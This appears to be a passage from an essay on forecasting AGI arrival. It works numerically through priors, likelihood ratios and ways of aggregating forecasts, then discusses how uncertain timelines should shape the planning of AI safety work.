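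It is more useful to ask forecasters about the connection itself. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Institute. The survey asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. We can learn from errors in answers like these well before AGI arrives. If someone says that a certain speed-up in research would double the rate of progress within a year, and the speed-up happens, we can check the forecast a year later.

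AI may also let researchers compare methods directly. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. A researcher could tell one copy of an agent to consider only specific signs named in advance, tell another to consider general trends as well, and give both the same few hundred questions about AI. Unlike people, the two copies would differ only in their instructions. The questions would have to be about events after the agent's training, and most would resolve within a year or two. The experiment would therefore show which method better predicts AI progress over that period, but not which better predicts when AGI will arrive.

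## A complete forecast worked through with numbers

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely AGI is to arrive from 2027 through 2036, given that it hasn't arrived before 2027. The priors come from the formulas for base rates, but the likelihood ratios are invented, so this example illustrates the method and doesn't estimate when AGI will arrive.

### Three priors and two likelihood ratios

The forecaster has three base rates for the decade: 2.6% from Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, 12.3% from Laplace's rule starting in 1956, and 40% from Laplace's rule starting in 2012. All three appear to use only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, so everything else we know about AI could count as evidence.

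This forecaster thinks the rest of what we know, taken together, is four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A colleague agrees, but also thinks METR's finding about faster research at Anthropic is five times as likely if AGI arrives by then, even after accounting for the other evidence, so the colleague's combined ratio is 4 × 5 = 20.

A prior of 12.3% is odds of 10 to 71. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises those odds to 40 to 71, or 36%, and a ratio of 20 raises them to 200 to 71, or 74%. The same calculation applies to the other priors.

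| Prior | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 20 | Difference due to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| 12.3% | 36% | 74% | 38 points |
| 40% | 73% | 93% | 20 points |
| Difference due to the prior | 63 points | 58 points | |

Changing the prior moves the forecast much more than changing the ratio does. This is true in odds as well as in percentage points, which understate changes near 0% and 100%. The highest prior has almost 25 times the odds of the lowest, while the two ratios differ by a factor of 5. On a log-odds scale, the prior accounts for two thirds of the distance between 10% and 93%, and the ratio accounts for one third.

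The forecaster can also work backwards from a forecast of 50%. Reaching it takes a ratio of about 37 when starting from the lowest prior, 7 from the middle one and 1.5 from the highest. Two people who both say 50% may therefore disagree greatly about how strong the evidence is.

### Combining the priors

A forecaster who can't choose between the priors might give each a third of the weight. Updating each prior by a ratio of 4 and then averaging the three posteriors gives 39.5%. But averaging the priors first gives 18.3%, which the same ratio raises to 47%.

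The answers differ because the evidence also bears on which prior to trust. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if AGI arrives by 2036 and 0.2 if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of 4. A prior that assigned a higher probability to AGI by 2036 also made the evidence more likely, so it should gain weight.

| Prior | Weight before | Probability it gave the evidence | Weight after | Posterior |
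|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 33.3% | 0.22 | 23.2% | 10% |
| 12.3% | 33.3% | 0.27 | 29.5% | 36% |
| 40% | 33.3% | 0.44 | 47.3% | 73% |

Averaging the posteriors with the new weights gives 47%, the same as updating the mixture directly. Averaging them with the old weights leaves out how well each prior predicted the evidence.

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) gives an extreme example. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Then both learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain it is mild, and Bob is still certain it is severe. Someone who trusts the two equally and hears only these new opinions should give each possibility 50%. Someone who trusts them equally and heard the original opinions knows that Bob thought an outbreak ten times as likely as Alice did, and should be about 91%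 sure it is severe.

Averaging posteriors is reasonable when we have only the posteriors, as with three published forecasts that don't state their priors. Updating the mixture is right when the forecaster knows the priors and treats them as rival accounts, one of which is roughly correct. That is the situation here, so 47% is the better answer if equal starting weights were reasonable. Both methods would give the same answer if the evidence were equally probable under every prior, because updating would then leave the weights unchanged.

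Both methods fail when the forecasts rest on different evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the likelihood ratios of independent evidence should be multiplied, which can put the answer outside the range of the forecasts. If two people both start at 12.3% and each finds independent evidence with a ratio of 4, both will report 36%. Someone who knows this should multiply the two ratios to get 16 and forecast 69%.

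Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer whether we average before or after updating. With a ratio of 4, it gives 35% for the three priors. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, lists this as an advantage of geometric averaging over ordinary averaging. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give an example of why someone might want it. If a company's board is liable for harm whenever its collective probability of that harm was above some threshold, the verdict shouldn't depend on whether a court averages the members' opinions before or after updating them on the evidence.

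The drawback is that the probabilities may no longer add up to 100%. If the forecaster averages the three priors' odds separately for AGI by 2036, AGI from 2037 to 2046, and AGI later or never, the results are 12.0%, 7.6% and 78.5%, which total about 98%. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can avoid both problems. Rescaling the figures to 100% would make the forecast for AGI by 2036 depend on how the forecaster had divided the later years.

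Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that averaging log odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean, has beaten averaging probabilities on Metaculus questions. That is a good reason to use the geometric mean on a crowd's forecasts when nobody knows how the members reached them. It is a weaker reason here, because the forecaster knows exactly where the priors came from, and the geometric mean would weight them equally no matter how badly one of them had predicted the evidence.

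Instead of averaging, a forecaster could keep a range of probabilities, which here would be 10% to 73%. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods for doing this. The range shows the disagreement, but it gives little help to anyone who has to decide what to do.

### Whether equal weights are reasonable

The years without AGI should affect the weights too, as they do in Davidson's report. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gave an 81% chance of no AGI from 1956 to the end of 2026. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.4% chance, or 6.7% if the count of years started in 2012.

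If the forecaster had given the three priors equal weights before any of these failures, the lowest would now have 91% of the weight. The mixed prior would be 5.6% instead of 18.3%, and a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to 19% instead of 47%. To have equal weights now, the forecaster would have had to give the lowest prior about 1.4% of the weight at the start. Such a low starting weight is hard to defend, given how implausible Laplace's early predictions were.

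One defence of equal weights is that other evidence supports the middle prior. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 was 15%. That is closer to 12.3% than to 2.6%, although it covered sixteen years and also used later start dates. A forecaster who keeps equal weights should give a reason like this and show the result without equal weights.

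### Taking deep learning out of the 40% prior

The choice of 2012 for the 40% prior already reflects deep learning's success, so a ratio of 4 that includes this success counts it twice. The mixture makes this worse by giving the 40% prior extra weight for fitting evidence that people used to choose it.

Moving the start date back to 1956 removes the problem and returns this prior to 12.3%. With a ratio of 4, its posterior falls from 73% to 36%. The mixed prior falls from 18.3% to 9.1%, and its posterior from 47% to 29%. Averaging the posteriors instead of the priors gives 27%, so the order of averaging now hardly matters.

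The correction lowers the forecast whatever the ratio. With a ratio of 20, the mixture falls from 82% to 67%. Someone who thinks there were already some good reasons in 2012 to treat deep learning as a new start could make a smaller correction. For example, removing half the difference on a logarithmic scale leaves a prior of about 23%, which a ratio of 4 raises to 55%.

The forecaster could instead keep the 40% and take deep learning out of the ratio. The later start date multiplied the odds by 4.7, so the ratio for the remaining evidence would be 4/4.7, or 0.85. The forecast would again be 36%. Making both corrections would remove the same evidence twice and give 11%.

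### A forecaster who counts only narrow signs

Another forecaster ignores general progress and waits for a specific sign, such as a model that forms new mathematical concepts by itself. They don't think this sign has appeared.

As in the fire-alarm example, the sign's absence matters more the further ahead of AGI the sign should appear. Suppose the sign always appears a fixed number of years before AGI and never otherwise, and that if AGI arrives by 2036, it is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years. If the sign comes five years ahead, its absence rules out the first five years, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

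| Sign comes before AGI by | Likelihood ratio | Prior 2.6% | Prior 12.3% | Prior 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 2.4% | 11% | 38% |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 25% |
| 9 years | 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

To get from 12.3% to around 1%, the forecaster needs a sign that they are sure would come about nine years before AGI. False alarms make little difference to these figures. If there is a 5% chance of seeing the sign by now even though AGI won't arrive by 2036, the ratio in the middle row rises only from 0.5 to 0.53.

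With a prior of 12.3% and a five-year sign, this forecaster is at 6.6%, while someone who ignores signs and uses a ratio of 4 for general evidence is at 36%. Their odds differ by a factor of 8. That is a large gap, but the highest and lowest priors differ by a factor of almost 25, so two people who accept the same kinds of evidence could be even further apart.

A forecaster can also count both kinds of evidence by multiplying their ratios, if the missing sign is equally informative whatever the general evidence shows. The combined ratio is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which raises the three priors to 5%, 22% and 57%.

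### How much each assumption matters

The forecaster can change the assumptions one at a time to find out which deserve the most work. The starting point below is the 29% forecast, which uses equal weights, the corrected third prior and a ratio of 4.

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Use only the 2.6% prior | 10% |
| Use only the 12.3% prior | 36% |
| Put the 40% prior back | 47% |
| Set the weights equal before the years of failure instead of after | 11% |
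| Use a ratio of 20 for the evidence | 67% |
| Also count a missing sign that should come five years before AGI | 17% |

The ratio of 20 has the largest effect, so a forecaster should look most carefully at METR's report and at whether the factor of 5 is additional to everything else. The forecaster should check the weights next, because changing them moves the forecast from 29% to 11% even when the evidence and the individual priors stay the same.

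### Reporting the result

A reader who sees only "29%" can't tell any of this. A fuller report can follow Davidson's table, which puts the inputs behind his low, central and high estimates side by side.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for 2027–2036 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Ratio for general evidence | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Ratio for the missing sign | 0.5 | 1 (not counted) | 1 (not counted) |
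| Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 | 5% | 29% | 74% |

The forecaster should put the definition of AGI and the date of the forecast above the table, and explain that 5–74% is the range across assumptions they consider defensible. It isn't an interval with a stated chance of containing the truth, because a probability of this kind has no single correct value.

The evidence that would change the forecast goes below the table. For example, with the same invented probabilities as in the earlier list of expected results, the forecast would rise from 29% to 34% if METR reports a time horizon above 100 hours by the end of 2027, and fall to 12% if it doesn't.

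It also helps to say whether the number has been adjusted toward other people's forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research usually states something close to his own view before any such adjustment, so that people don't defer to views that were themselves formed by deferring to others.

Readers making plans will also want probabilities for other dates, since a 29% chance of AGI by 2036 is compatible with a median of 2045 or with AGI never arriving.

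### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should keep their timelines wide and plan for the whole range. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he put his median for transformative AI at 2038 but said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

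Ord mainly argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a few particular years. Someone that confident has to assume that equally informed people are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. He adds that forecasters known for early dates often have wide distributions too. In a forecast from before the autumn updates, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

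The example above gives some support to this, because reasonable choices of prior and ratio led to anything from 5% to 74%, and nobody has a decisive argument for one set of choices. Greenblatt says that taking other experts into account makes his own distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later, but also raises his probability of very early dates.

A wide timeline also doesn't justify choosing whichever date is convenient. Ord compares an official who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists related mistakes, including using a single estimate without its error bars and choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

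Ord is more worried that people already working on AI safety will neglect slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving before then. The book would therefore keep 80% of the value it would have without that risk. It is still the better choice if, without the risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best immediate project.

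Greenblatt agrees that timelines are uncertain but thinks most people should focus on early dates, because their work would do more good if AI arrives soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risks are probably greater. It is also easier to plan for a world that looks like today's, with the same companies and techniques. He expects most work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI arrives later, and work aimed at late dates to be less useful if AI arrives early.

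This can change Ord's example considerably. Suppose work matters three times as much if AI arrives within five years. The 20% chance of early arrival then has a weight of 0.6, against 0.8 for later arrival, and the book keeps only 57% of its value. It would have to be 1.75 times as good as the immediate project to be worth as much. Ord's advice could still hold for the right author, since he thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

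But the extra value of early work may be smaller than Greenblatt thinks. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if people prevent AI from taking over, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people will seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 case.

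Forethought concludes that the best arrival dates to plan for depend on the work. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can probably reduce the risk of takeover most if advanced AI arrives early in a range of 2 to 10 years. Donors can do more if it arrives late in that range, because new organisations need time to spend large sums well. Work on making the future better, assuming no takeover, probably does the most good if advanced AI is more than ten years away.

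Whatever the right multiplier is, it should be used in planning and kept out of the forecast. Planning weights are easy to confuse with probabilities because both can be calculated by multiplying odds. If work is three times as valuable when AGI arrives by 2036, the odds of 29 to 71 become 87 to 71, and the early dates get 55% of the weight in planning, though the probability of AGI by 2036 is still 29%.
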